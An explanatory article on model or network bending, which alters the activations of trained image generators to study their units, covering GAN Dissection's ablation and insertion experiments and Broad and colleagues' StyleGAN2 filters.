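# Model bending: altering the inside of a trained neural network to find out what its parts do

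## What it means to bend a trained network

Model bending, also called network bending, means changing the internal computation of a trained neural network while it runs, without retraining it, and observing the effect on the output. For example, someone might take the numbers leaving one part of an image generator and multiply them by five, rotate them by 45 degrees, or set them to zero, then compare the new picture with the one the unaltered generator makes from the same starting point. Artists took up the technique to get pictures and sounds a generator would not otherwise produce. People have since also used it to find out what the parts of a model do. Abuzuraiq and Pasquier (2025), in *Explainability-in-Action*, hold that artists who bend a model interactively can develop an intuition about how each component influences the output. Cole, Fiebrink and Grierson (2026), in *Real-Time AttentionBender*,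 present their tool for video models as both an expressive instrument and a way to probe the model's internals.

### Weights and activations

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another list, which the next layer takes in. The simplest kind of layer computes σ(Wx + b), where x is the input list, W is a table of numbers called weights, b is a list of numbers called biases, and σ is a fixed non-linear function, such as one that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each number in the output list is the activation of one unit in the layer for that input.

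Training sets the weights through many small adjustments that reduce some measure of error, and afterwards they stay the same whatever the input. The network computes its activations anew each time it runs, and they vary with the input.

Many image networks have convolutional layers, which slide small filters of weights across a grid. Each unit in such a layer outputs a grid of activations, called an activation map. Researchers also call the unit a feature or a channel. The maps often correspond to things a person can recognise. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes a unit in a generator of church pictures whose map matched the regions where trees appeared, even though the trees looked quite different from one picture to the next.

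### How a generator makes an image

An image generator of this type starts from a latent code, a list of random numbers. The early layers turn the code into many small activation maps, and later layers enlarge and combine these until the last one gives the colours of the pixels. *Network Bending* (Broad, Leymarie and Grierson) uses the generator StyleGAN2, whose face model has 512 units in its first layer, each with a map of 8 by 8 values, and 32 units in its last, each with a map of 1024 by 1024. If everything else is held fixed, the same code gives the same picture, so any difference between a run with the bend and a run without it must come from the bend.

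Bau and colleagues split a generator in two at some layer and note that the activations there must contain all the information about the image, since the remaining layers receive no other input. The activations must therefore include information about any trees in the image, but it remains open how the layer encodes that information and whether a small set of units carries most of it.

Their generators, like StyleGAN2, are generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. After training, the generator makes an image in a single pass, without the discriminator.

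To train a diffusion model, a program gradually adds noise to real images, and a network learns to predict the noise and remove it. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network many times, removing a little more noise each time. In earlier image models, this network is a U-Net, named for its shape, in which a series of blocks shrinks the maps and a matching series expands them again. Broad (2024), in *Expanding the Generative Space*, likens the U-Net to an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it) with added skip connections, which carry maps directly from the shrinking side to the expanding side. Most such systems denoise a compressed version of the image, which a separate decoder then turns into pixels. They also use a text encoder to convert the prompt into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that guide the process.

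This design affects how the results of a bend can be interpreted. A change inserted into the U-Net acts at every subsequent denoising step unless the user restricts it to some of them. Each step works on the result of the previous one, so later steps may amplify the change or undo it. A bend in the middle blocks also leaves the skip connections intact, so information can still bypass the bend through them.

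### The transformer layer

Language models, and by now most leading image and video generators, use a different kind of layer, the transformer layer. A transformer handles a sequence of positions, each standing for a piece of text or a patch of an image, and keeps a running list of numbers for every position. This running list is the residual stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of 2026, writes the work of one layer of a language model as two additions, here in simplified notation:

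x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

The feed-forward part treats each position by itself, passing its numbers through a wide hidden layer and back. Attention moves information between positions. Several attention heads usually do this side by side, and each computes three lists for every position: a query, a key and a value. Cole and Grierson (2026), in *AttentionBender*, give the standard formula:

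Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all positions, and d is the length of a key. The product QKᵀ scores how well each query matches each key. Softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1 for each query, and the table of weights is the attention map. Each position then receives an average of the values, weighted by the map.

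In self-attention the queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence, while in cross-attention the queries come from the image or video and the keys and values come from the prompt. A cross-attention map therefore shows how strongly each part of the picture draws on each word. When Cole and Grierson plotted the maps for a video of a white horse galloping in a field, the weights for "horse" were highest where the horse would end up, and those for "field" highlighted the background.

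Each part of a layer only adds to the stream, so if we ignore the rescaling steps between layers, the stream at any depth equals the initial embeddings plus everything the components have added so far. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats this sum as central to the analysis of language models because it splits the computation into separate contributions. Removing an attention head removes one term from the sum, but it can also change what later components add, since they all take the sum as input. The effect at the output therefore includes both the lost term and these later changes.

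### The definition

Broad, Berns and colleagues (2021), in *Active Divergence with Generative Deep Learning*, a survey of ways to make generators depart from their training data, define bending on a network of two layers. Left alone, the network produces the sample p′ = σ(W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂). Bending puts one more function between the layers:

u = σ(W₂ f(σ(W₁x + b₁), y) + b₂)

Here x is the latent code, W₁ and b₁ are the weights and biases of the first layer, and σ is the non-linear function, so σ(W₁x + b₁) is the list of first-layer activations. The bending operation is f, and y is its setting, such as a factor of 5 or an angle of 45 degrees. W₂ and b₂ are the weights and biases of the second layer, and u is the bent output. Both formulas use the same values for the weights and biases. Because f applies to every latent code, a bend alters the whole range of images that the generator can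 make.

A network small enough to calculate by hand can illustrate bending. Let the activation function σ leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, and let the input be (2, 1). The first hidden unit has weights 1 and 1 and bias 0, so its activation is 2 + 1 = 3. The second has weights 2 and −1 and bias −1, so its activation is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2. The output unit has weights 1 and 2 and bias 1, so the output is 3 + 2·2 + 1 = 8, which could represent the brightness of a pixel. Setting the second hidden unit's activation to zero changes the output to 3 + 0 + 1 = 4.

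| Run | Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | (2, 1) | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Unit 2 set to zero | (2, 1) | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Unit 1 set to zero | (2, 1) | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Unit 2 multiplied by 5 | (2, 1) | 3 | 10 | 24 |
| Normal | (1, 2) | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Unit 2 set to zero | (1, 2) | 3 | 0 | 4 |

The second unit accounts for half of the brightness on the input (2, 1). On (1, 2) its activation is already zero, so removing it changes nothing. Someone who tried only (1, 2) would conclude that the unit has no effect.

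### Four choices in every bend

Anyone who bends a network has to choose which part to change, which operation to apply, which inputs to test it on, and how to measure the result.

A bend can be applied to a whole layer, a group of units, or a single unit; any part that can be changed by itself counts as a component. Cole and colleagues' video tool lets users choose self-attention, cross-attention or the feed-forward part, then limit the bend to certain denoising steps, layers, words of the prompt, or individual hidden neurons. Each feed-forward part has nearly 9,000 of these neurons. They give a practical reason for this precision: "Global modifications often destroy the latent outright". A user can learn little about any one component from a ruined image.

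*Network Bending*, by Broad and colleagues, describes several operations. Some act on each number x of an activation map separately: ablation (x · 0), inversion (1 − x), multiplication by a chosen factor, and thresholding, which gives 1 at or above a chosen level and 0 below it. Others treat the map as a small picture and reflect, shift, resize or rotate it, or thicken or thin its bright areas. Bau and colleagues add insertion, which forces a unit up to a chosen high value. The operation can also be learned. *Hacking Generative Models with Differentiable Network Bending* (2023) replaces f with a small trainable network, and the generator's own weights can stay unchanged. Even removing an activation requires choosing a value to replace it, and zero is only one option.

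The choice of inputs deserves more attention than it gets, as the example of the second unit on (1, 2) shows. To illustrate their plugin, Abuzuraiq and Pasquier rotate the activations in selected layers for one prompt and one random seed. This shows that a layer can affect a portrait, but it is hardly enough to establish what the layer does for pictures in general. Bau and colleagues average over many latent codes and many positions in the image, so that their estimate of a unit's effect does not depend on one unrepresentative picture.

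Most artists judge the results by eye, which suits their purpose and catches changes nobody thought to look for, but also makes it easy to see what one expects to see. The alternative is to decide beforehand what to count. *GAN Dissection* uses a separate segmentation model, trained to label the objects in a scene, to mark the tree pixels before and after the change. Others can check the resulting number, but it misses anything the segmentation model has no label for. Cole and colleagues acknowledge that their live tool still needs rigorous evaluation, including a systematic mapping of layers to visual effects.

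### What people call bending

The word "bending", borrowed from the circuit bending of electronic toys and instruments, has different meanings for different people. In the founding work, it refers only to changes to activations. In their survey, Broad and colleagues state that bending leaves the weights and layout of the trained model unchanged, and they classify changes to weights as "model rewriting". An example of model rewriting is *Neural Glitch* (2018), a series for which the artist Mario Klingemann randomly altered, deleted or exchanged the weights of trained GANs.

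Later authors define bending differently. *Network Bending as Circuit-Bending Inspired Live Neural Synthesis Hacking* (Kotowski and Font, 2026) defines network bending as the hands-on modification of weights and biases while a model generates sound, which is nearly the reverse of the original definition. Cole and Grierson bend attention maps, whereas the earlier work bent the activation maps of units. Abuzuraiq and Pasquier use the term "model bending" and include the text embeddings and the decoder that produces the final pixels. They acknowledge that their usage departs from the original. However, Abuzuraiq's project page for the same plugin, *Model Bending (ComfyUI)*, defines the term as manipulating a model's activations at specific points during generation.

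The disagreement is partly about how to describe the same change. In the two-unit network, changing the second unit's outgoing weight from 2 to 0 gives exactly the same outputs as setting its activation to zero, for every input. But thresholding an activation can't be reproduced on all inputs by any choice of outgoing weight. In all these practices, somebody changes the internal computation of a trained network at run time, without retraining it, and observes the output. This broad sense of bending also includes rerouting, which leaves the layers intact but changes their order or skips some of them.

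### The question a bend is supposed to answer

Bau and colleagues ask whether the units that match trees cause the trees to appear or merely correlate with them. Intervening is the right way to find out, because if setting the units to zero makes the trees vanish, the output depended on those units. That alone doesn't show what the units do when nobody is interfering.

The small network shows why the step can fail. Suppose that its natural inputs are never negative. The activations (3, 0), from zeroing the second unit, also occur when the unaltered network runs on the input (1, 2). The activations (0, 2), from zeroing the first unit, never occur naturally, because the first unit is at zero only when both inputs are zero, and then the second unit is at zero too. The activations (3, 10) can't occur naturally either, because the second unit never exceeds 5 when the first is at 3. The outputs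 5 and 24 in the table are real, but they are the last layer's responses to states that no natural input produces.

Anyone can check this on paper with two units, but nobody can with thousands of units in each of dozens of layers. The opposite error is also possible, because removing an important component may not change the output if other components carry the same information. Anyone who bends a network, whether a face generator or a language model, therefore has to ask when a change in the output shows what a component does in normal use.

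## Switching units off and on in an image generator

*GAN Dissection*, the source of the tree units mentioned earlier, was the first systematic attempt to find out what the units of a GAN do. Bau and colleagues studied Progressive GANs, a family of generators that predates StyleGAN2. Each was trained on photographs of a single type of scene, such as churches, kitchens or conference rooms. The researchers intervened mostly in the fourth layer, which has 512 units, each with a map of 8 by 8 values. They looked for units whose maps coincided with a type of object in the picture, then forced those units off and on to see whether the object disappeared and appeared.

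### Matching units to objects

To locate the objects, Bau and colleagues used their segmentation network. For a given class, such as tree, door or sofa, its output is a mask of the pixels where it finds that class. The researchers then enlarged a unit's activation map to the size of the image and marked every pixel where it exceeded a threshold, which gave a second mask. Their measure of agreement is the intersection over union (IoU):

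IoU(u, c) = (pixels in both masks) / (pixels in at least one mask)

Here u is the unit, c is the class, and both counts are averages over many generated images. Suppose a unit's mask covers 300 pixels, the tree mask covers 400, and they share 200. Together they cover 500, so the IoU is 200/500 = 0.4. The threshold is the level at which the unit's mask best predicts the object's mask. This is measured on separate images as the mutual information of the two masks divided by their joint entropy.

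Simpler measures of agreement can mislead. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of an imaginary unit that is active on pictures of pets. One simple measure is the share of the unit's active pictures that fit a label, and it is as high for "animal" as for "pet". Another is the share of the labelled pictures on which the unit is active, and it is as high for "dog" and "cat" as for "pet". Only "pet" gets the top IoU score. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng tested 18 measures, and IoU was one of five that reliably gave lower scores to labels that were too narrow or too broad.

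The IoU scores in *GAN Dissection* are fairly low. One unit of a dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, and one unit of a living-room generator matched sofas with 0.29. In the comparisons between models, a unit counted as a match if its IoU exceeded 0.05 and its mask was right on more than 75% of pixels. The second condition is easy to meet for a small object, since an empty mask is 95% accurate for anything that covers 5% of the picture. Still, the table unit was active on tables of many colours, materials and shapes, seen from different angles, so it can't have been responding to one fixed pattern of pixels. Many units also matched the same object. In one layer of the dining-room generator, 31 of the 512 units matched tables or parts of tables, and in a layer of the living-room generator, 65 units matched sofas.

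Units that match objects are concentrated in the middle of the network. In the living-room generator, the first layer had almost none, though two units tended to match the ceiling. Layers 4 to 7 had many units that matched objects and their parts, while units from layer 10 onwards matched materials, edges and colours.

### Forcing the units to zero or to a high value

To find out whether the matching units also cause the object, Bau and colleagues took a set of units U and produced two altered versions of each image. In the ablated version x_a, the activations of U are zero. In the version with insertion, x_i, they equal a constant k, which is each unit's average activation at places where the class appears. The rest of the network runs as usual. The average causal effect of U on class c is then

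δ(U→c) = E[s_c(x_i)] − E[s_c(x_a)]

where s_c is 1 where the segmentation network finds class c and 0 elsewhere, and E is the average over latent codes and locations. Dividing by the share of the unaltered images that the class covers makes rare and common classes comparable. For example, if doors normally cover 2% of the picture, 3% after insertion and 0.5% after ablation, the effect is (3 − 0.5)/2 = 1.25. A set of units that raised doors to 4.5% on insertion and left them at 2% on ablation would also score 1.25. The score therefore mixes two findings that are worth looking at separately.

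The next problem is which units to put in the set. There are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units out of 512, so nobody can try them all. Bau and colleagues instead gave every unit u a dial α_u between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly the intervention applies to it. Partial ablation multiplies the unit's activation r_u by 1 − α_u, and partial insertion replaces it with α_u·k_u + (1 − α_u)·r_u. Because the dials move continuously, a program can adjust all of them a little at a time in whichever direction lowers

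−δ(α→c) + λ‖α‖₂

The first term rewards a large causal effect. The second penalises large dial settings, so only units that contribute a lot keep a high value. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

The search starts by setting each unit's dial in proportion to the unit's IoU for the class. Most locations are useless for learning about a rare object such as a door, so the object is present in half of the training locations. In the other half, it is absent but would appear if every unit in the layer were set to its value k. At the end, the researchers kept the 20 units with the highest dials. They fixed the number to compare classes and models on equal terms, so 20 is not an estimate of how many units an object has.

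### Which objects disappeared

In the conference-room generator, zeroing 20 units removed most of the people, and zeroing other sets of 20 removed most of the curtains and windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely vanished. How easily an object could be removed also depended on the type of scene. Windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as tables and chairs were from conference rooms, and in some scenes paintings or similar objects replaced the windows.

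Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when it always appears in the training pictures of a scene, as chairs do in conference rooms. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out redundancy. If a generator has 60 units for chairs and 20 are set to zero, the other 40 may still produce chairs, so ablation can miss what the 20 do.

In a follow-up, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found evidence that several units contribute to one kind of object in this way. The peak activation of one unit in a kitchen generator predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether the picture would have a large window, yet the generator often made large windows while the unit was inactive. In the church generator, they zeroed the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees, and the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3% over 10,000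 images.

The new pictures showed walls and windows where trees had vanished. The researchers take this as a sign that the generator computes parts of the building even when trees hide them. But the ablation happens at a layer with only 8 by 8 locations, and later layers produce the fine detail of a wall. Those layers may fill the gap with whatever suits the surroundings, as they would if there had never been a tree.

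### Repairing flawed images, and the random-unit control

Some units were most active on pictures with visible defects. To find them, Bau and colleagues looked at the ten pictures, out of 1,000, that most activated each unit in the fourth layer. In about ten minutes they had picked out 20 "artifact" units, and they then set the output of all 20 to zero.

They measured the result with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Editing*, give the formula:

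FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_rΣ_g)^½)

An image classifier turns every picture into a list of features. μ_r and μ_g are the average lists for the real and generated pictures, Σ_r and Σ_g are the covariance matrices of their features, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. A lower FID means the two sets of pictures are more alike.

Zeroing the artifact units cut the FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while zeroing 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human raters found the repaired pictures more realistic than the originals 72.4% of the time. For pictures with random units removed, the figure was 49.9%, about what chance would give. *On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a summary of the same work, gives somewhat different figures but shows the same pattern (an FID of 52.87 falling to 32.11, against 52.27 for random units).

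The random-unit control tests whether removing any 20 units would improve the score, for instance by smoothing the pictures. If so, zeroing the random set should have helped too. But the artifact units were highly active on the 10,000 test images, so zeroing them probably removed more activation than zeroing 20 random units. Random units with equally high activations on the same images would have made a fairer comparison. The choice of images also means that the gain applies to flawed pictures, not to the generator's average output.

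Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, ran a similar test on three Progressive GANs. For each network, they used 1,000 pictures that people had marked as flawed. They compared removing units at random with two ways of choosing them. The first, an automatic method from *GAN Dissection*, ranks each unit by the FID of the pictures that activate it most. The second, their own method, trains a classifier to recognise flawed pictures, marks the regions that drive its classification, and picks the units whose maps overlap those regions. The table gives the FID after each.

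| Units removed | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Random | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Ranked by FID | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Overlap with flawed regions | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |

Random removal made all three sets worse here, so it isn't always harmless. Removing units by FID ranking improved the churches and bedrooms but damaged the faces more than random removal did. This doesn't overturn the original result, which rested on 20 units that people had picked by eye, only 10 of which the automatic ranking had found. But a method that finds harmful units for one kind of picture may fail for another. Tousi and colleagues also found that, in one church picture, removing more units shrank a stain but degraded the trees and the building.

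### Inserting doors

For the insertion test, Bau and colleagues set the church generator's 20 door units to their high values at a single location of the 8 by 8 map. On a building, this usually produced a door whose size, angle, material and style suited the wall, even though the values were the same each time. Spots that already had a window worked especially well. No door appeared in the sky or on a tree. The 2020 follow-up repeated the test at every location in 10,000 images and found the same dependence on context.

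The researchers also traced the change through the later layers. It grew until about layer 12, and it had a larger effect on the last layers near buildings than near trees or sky. Something after the fourth layer therefore suppresses doors in the wrong places, but Bau and colleagues could not explain how. The suppression may not reflect a rule about doors. The generator may never produce door activations in the middle of the sky by itself, and the later layers may just respond weakly to them.

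Insertion can show that units are sufficient to produce an object in a suitable setting, which ablation can't. Many kinds of damage would make trees vanish, so their disappearance doesn't show that the removed units produce trees. But damage is very unlikely to produce a well-formed door that fits its wall. A successful insertion, together with the random-unit control, which accounts for the effects of removing units in general, therefore makes a much better case for a causal role than a disappearance alone.

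Ablation and insertion can also give different results. Ranka and Chopra (2026), in *Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures*, studied optical illusions in which two identical patches look different to people because of their surroundings. In a diffusion model of churches, they found 140 channels in one layer that responded differently to the two patches. Zeroing these channels reduced the difference in a later layer by 43.8%, against an average of 4.7% for 500 random sets of the same size. The reduction fell to a median of 21.8% when they chose the channels without using the image they tested. They then tried a form of insertion by copying activations from a run on an illusion into a run on a matching picture without one, and the pixels did not measurably change. The channels clearly matter to the model's internal signal, but the ablation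 test, which was measured inside the network, did not reveal that this signal has no visible effect on the picture.

### What depends on the segmentation network

Apart from the artifact test, nearly every number in *GAN Dissection* relies on the segmentation network, which recognises 336 object classes, 29 object parts and 25 materials. One unit in the living-room generator was active on the white bars at the top and bottom of letterboxed pictures, but the network has no category for these bars.

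Bau and colleagues checked the labels against human judgement for the 512 units of one layer in that generator. For 201 of the units, at least half of the people who looked at the unit's most active regions agreed on a word. The segmentation network gave a confident label to 154 of these units and missed the other 47. Most raters accepted 149 of the 154 labels as accurate. In the five disputed cases, the people may have been misled, since they had seen only the 20 pictures that activated the unit most, while the network had used 1,000. For example, one unit that people called "sofa" was active mostly on ceilings.

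Errors in the masks matter more for the causal measurements. The segmentation network reached an average IoU of only 23.4% for objects on its own benchmark, according to the 2020 follow-up. Random mistakes should largely cancel out when the same network labels thousands of pictures before and after a change, but systematic ones won't. The network detected sky, ground and buildings in an older GAN's distorted bedrooms. An intervention can also distort a picture, so some of the missing "trees" may be trees that the network no longer recognises. The risk is greater because the same network guides the search for units and scores the result, so the search may favour units whose removal makes it mislabel the picture.

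Human judges don't make these particular errors. In *DifFRACT* (2026), a study of features inside recent diffusion models, annotators compared pictures with and without an intervention in ten of the experiments. They chose from a fixed set of answers and did not know which pictures had the intervention. Human annotation costs more than running a segmentation network, but it avoids using the same method to select the features and evaluate them.

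### From testing units to editing pictures

Insertion and ablation soon became tools for editing photographs. Bau, Strobelt and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior*, built GANPaint, an editor in which the user paints with objects instead of colours. The program first finds fourth-layer activations z from which the generator can roughly reproduce the user's photograph. When the user paints over a region, it computes

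z_edited = (1 − α)·z + α·(s·p)

where α is 1 for the chosen object's units inside the region and 0 elsewhere, p holds the average activations for that object, and s is the strength. A positive s adds the object, and s = 0 erases it. The program then spends up to 30 seconds adjusting the later layers' activations so that the rest of the photograph stays as it was. Chairs again proved stubborn: after one attempt to erase them, shapes like chair legs remained.

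Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, changed the weights instead. They treated a layer as a memory W that maps a key k, the incoming activations at one location, to a value v, the pattern that the layer draws there, so that v ≈ Wk. To attach a new value to a key k*, such as a tree where the generator would have put a dome, they replaced the old weights W₀ with

W₁ = W₀ + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

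C is a table of how keys vary together across many images, and Λ is a list of numbers that makes the new weights produce the desired value. The added term is a rank-one matrix, meaning its rows are all multiples of a single list, so it has little effect on keys unlike k*. Real layers are not purely linear, so the program finds Λ for them by optimisation. The researchers used such an edit to reverse the link between windows and reflections in a generator of kitchen images, so that adding windows made the tabletops duller. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) extended the method to networks that recognise images.

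One experiment compared zeroing units with a rank-one edit to the network's weights. A StyleGAN2 church generator sometimes added text like the watermarks on stock photographs. In 1,000 pictures, there were 64 watermarks in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Zeroing the 30 units most correlated with the text removed all the middle watermarks but left 6 at the bottom. Zeroing 60 units still left 4 and began to alter the churches. The rank-one edit removed every watermark with few other changes. It acts along one direction that combines many units, and the watermark seems to have matched such a direction more closely than any set of whole units. If so, switching whole units off would either leave part of the pattern in place or remove other things with it.

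## Filters inserted into StyleGAN2, the first network bending

Bau and colleagues switched units off and on to find out what they do. In 2020 Terence Broad, Frederic Fol Leymarie and Mick Grierson used the same kind of intervention in art, to make pictures that a generator would not produce by itself. Their method, which they called network bending, treats every activation map as a small greyscale picture and runs it through an ordinary image filter before passing it to the next layer. They argued that this also reveals functions that ablation misses.

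### From circuit bending to active divergence

Network bending takes its name from circuit bending, the practice of rewiring cheap electronic devices, often toys or keyboards, to get sounds that the maker never intended. The musician Reed Ghazala discovered the effect in the late 1960s, when a metal object fell into an open amplifier and short-circuited it, and he coined the term "circuit bending" in 1992. According to Broad, the working title of the network bending paper was "hacking the computational graph". Cole and Grierson name other precursors, such as Nam June Paik's hacked hardware and Stan Brakhage's physical alterations to film.

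Network bending began with a remark by Grierson, the thesis supervisor, after Broad presented the results of two earlier projects. In one, two generators learned to imitate each other without any training pictures. In the other, further training made a face generator's faces look less and less real. Grierson liked the results but wanted something more interactive and, as Broad recalls, wished to "stick my hand in the model and squeeze it". Broad also had reservations, because both projects reduced the variety of the pictures and nobody could repeat the face experiments without the exact saved models and random seeds.

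In 2020, Sebastian Berns and Simon Colton named the wider aim active divergence. Training normally brings a generator's distribution P′ as close as possible to the distribution P of its training pictures, which lowers the divergence D(P‖P′). Active divergence means deliberately producing a new distribution U that approximates neither P nor any other existing set of data. Broad and colleagues survey several ways to do this. Some artists train a finished model on a second collection of pictures and stop halfway. Others mix the weights of two models, or feed the output of one model into another. With bending, inserting the filter is enough to turn P′ into U.

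In the abstract of the first preprint, from May 2020, Broad and colleagues also hoped to increase understanding of how such "black-box systems" can be interpreted. The abstract of the 2021 conference paper omits this scientific aim, and the new title refers to "expressive manipulation" instead. A longer journal version followed in December 2021 and extended the method to sound. At about the same time as the original work, Justin Pinkney independently built filters into a StyleGAN "playground" for the programming environment Matlab, and another developer, Pouliot, enlarged and tiled the activation maps to make bigger pictures.

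### Ten operations on an activation map

The table lists the operations that Broad and colleagues implemented. In the formulas, x is one number in a map and (i, j) is its position, measured from the centre. The last column shows what each operation does to the row 0, 0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.

| Operation | Formula | The row becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | x → x · 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Inversion | x → 1 − x | 1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.6, 1 |
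| Multiplication by p | x → x · p | 0, 1, 4.5, 2, 0 (p = 5) |
| Threshold at t | x → 1 if x ≥ t, otherwise 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 (t = 0.5) |
| Reflection | (i, j) → (−i, j) or (i, −j) | 0, 0.4, 0.9, 0.2, 0 |
| Translation by (a, b) | (i, j) → (i + a, j + b) | 0, 0, 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 (one step right) |
| Scaling by k | (i, j) → (k·i, k·j) | a narrower peak (k = 0.6) |
| Rotation by θ | (i, j) → (i cos θ − j sin θ, i sin θ + j cos θ) | 0, 0.4, 0.9, 0.2, 0 (θ = 180°) |
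| Erosion with radius r | x → smallest value within distance r | 0, 0, 0.2, 0, 0 (r = 1) |
| Dilation with radius r | x → largest value within distance r | 0.2, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.4 (r = 1) |

These operations do not all test the same thing. If a unit is idle, meaning its map is zero everywhere, then ablating it, multiplying it by 5 or moving its pattern has no effect. But inverting it sets the whole map to 1, which amounts to insertion.

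The user lists each bend in a settings file, giving the layer, the operation, its setting, the way of choosing units, and a detail of that choice. The units can be the whole layer, a random share of it, or one of the groups described below. A file can contain any number of bends, so one picture may pass through an inversion in layer 2, a threshold on half the units of layer 6, and a multiplication of one group in layer 6. Such combinations are useful to an artist, but they make it very hard to trace an effect to its cause.

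### The same filter in early and late layers

To compare layers, Broad and colleagues applied four filters to every unit of a layer in StyleGAN2's face model: a rotation by 45 degrees, a scaling by 0.6, a threshold of 0.5 and a dilation with a radius of 2. The same filter at the same setting produced drastically different pictures depending on the layer.

Part of the difference comes from the size of the maps. Dilation with a radius of 2 spreads a bright point over a disc five values wide. That is more than 60% of the picture's width in the first layer, where a map is 8 values wide, but about 0.5% in the last layer, where it is 1,024 values wide. A dilation in the last layer would need a radius of about 320 to cover the same share. Using the same radius in every layer may therefore make the early layers look more important than they are. The settings for rotation, scaling and the threshold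 don't depend on map size, so their effects must differ between layers because of what the maps contain and how many layers come afterwards.

After a change in layer 1, another 15 layers add detail to the altered maps. Broad's first experiments, which ablated or inverted maps, had their strongest effects in the first few layers. These experiments led to *Teratome* (2020), a series of images named after teratomas, tumours that can contain hair, teeth and bone. The images have the surface quality of photographic portraits, but the anatomy is impossible. This suggests that the early layers set the layout and that later layers add convincing skin and hair to whatever layout results. After a change in layer 15, only one layer remains, and it can do little to rearrange the picture.

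Rotating or shifting the maps also tests the layers that come after the bend. Let A be the activation maps, R a rotation and G the rest of the generator. If G treated all directions alike, rotating the maps would simply rotate the picture:

G(R(A)) = R(G(A))

StyleGAN2 is not equivariant to rotation, which means that rotating its maps does not rotate every part of the image with them. When someone animates a rotation or a shift of the maps, the large shapes move but the fine details stick to fixed pixels. According to Broad, the NVIDIA researchers who built StyleGAN2 attributed this "texture sticking" to unintended information about position, which later layers pick up from the borders of the image, from noise added to each pixel, and from aliasing, a distortion that occurs when a grid is too coarse for the pattern on it. The researchers redesigned the generator as StyleGAN3, whose layers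 are equivariant to shifts or to rotations.

Broad believes that network bending, which the StyleGAN3 paper cites, influenced the redesign. The rotation experiment is a good example of a bend that exposes a real property of a network, because the position information is there even without the rotation. But that property belongs to the later layers, so the experiment shows nothing specific about the units whose maps were rotated.

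### Sorting 5,056 units into 68 groups

The face model has 5,056 units in 16 layers, too many to control one by one. Broad and colleagues also found that changing a single unit rarely had a meaningful effect, which they attributed to redundancy. But Broad noticed that in about one of every 50 to 100 pictures, changing a random set of units left the eyes or mouth intact, or altered them in a way that other sets did not. This suggested looking for sets of units that work together.

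The method for finding them works on one layer at a time:

1. Generate 1,000 pictures from random latent codes and save the activation map of every unit in the layer.
2. Train a small convolutional network to identify, from a single map, which unit produced it. In layer 1 there are 512 possible answers. Just before the answer, the network has a bottleneck: everything it has extracted from the map must fit into 10 numbers.
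3. Discard the final part that gives the answer. Run each unit's 1,000 maps through the rest, and average the resulting lists of 10 numbers. Each unit now has one list that describes the typical shape of its maps.
4. Sort the lists into groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

The bottleneck is meant to discard information. Ten numbers are too few to cleanly separate hundreds of units, so the network tends to give similar numbers to units whose maps have similar shapes. The researchers accepted a less accurate classifier because they only needed a measure of similarity.

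K-means starts by picking k of the lists at random as centres. It assigns every unit to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats these two steps. Each round lowers, or at least does not raise, the total

Σ_u ‖v_u − m_g(u)‖²

where v_u is the list for unit u and m_g(u) is the centre of the unit's group. The researchers set k to 5 in layers 1 to 8, 4 in layers 9 to 12, and 3 in layers 13 to 16, which makes 68 groups in all. A group in one of the first eight layers has about 100 units on average, five times as many as the sets that Bau and colleagues zeroed. Users can also run the clustering on a single picture, for instance to get custom controls for a portrait of one person.

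Clustering the units this way requires no labels, which is a great advantage. Bau and colleagues could only find objects that their segmentation network recognised, and labelling their own collections is impractical for most artists. But k-means returns five groups whether or not the layer has five kinds of unit, and a different random start can give different groups. Broad and colleagues don't report testing how stable their groups are. Units with similar maps can also have different functions. A unit that helps to draw spectacles and one that helps to draw eyelids would both be active around the eyes, so the clustering might well put them together.

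### What the groups seemed to control

Broad and colleagues illustrate the groups by bending several of them and comparing the results with the same unaltered face.

| Layer of the group | Operation | Visible effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Multiplied by −1 | The facial features disappear |
| 3 | Multiplied by 5 | The layout of the face is deformed |
| 6 | Ablated | The eyes disappear |
| 6 | Dilated with radius 2 | The nose grows |
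| 9 | Multiplied by 5 | Textures and edges are distorted |
| 10 | Multiplied by −1 | The highlights on the face are inverted |
| 15 | Multiplied by 0.1 | The colours fade |

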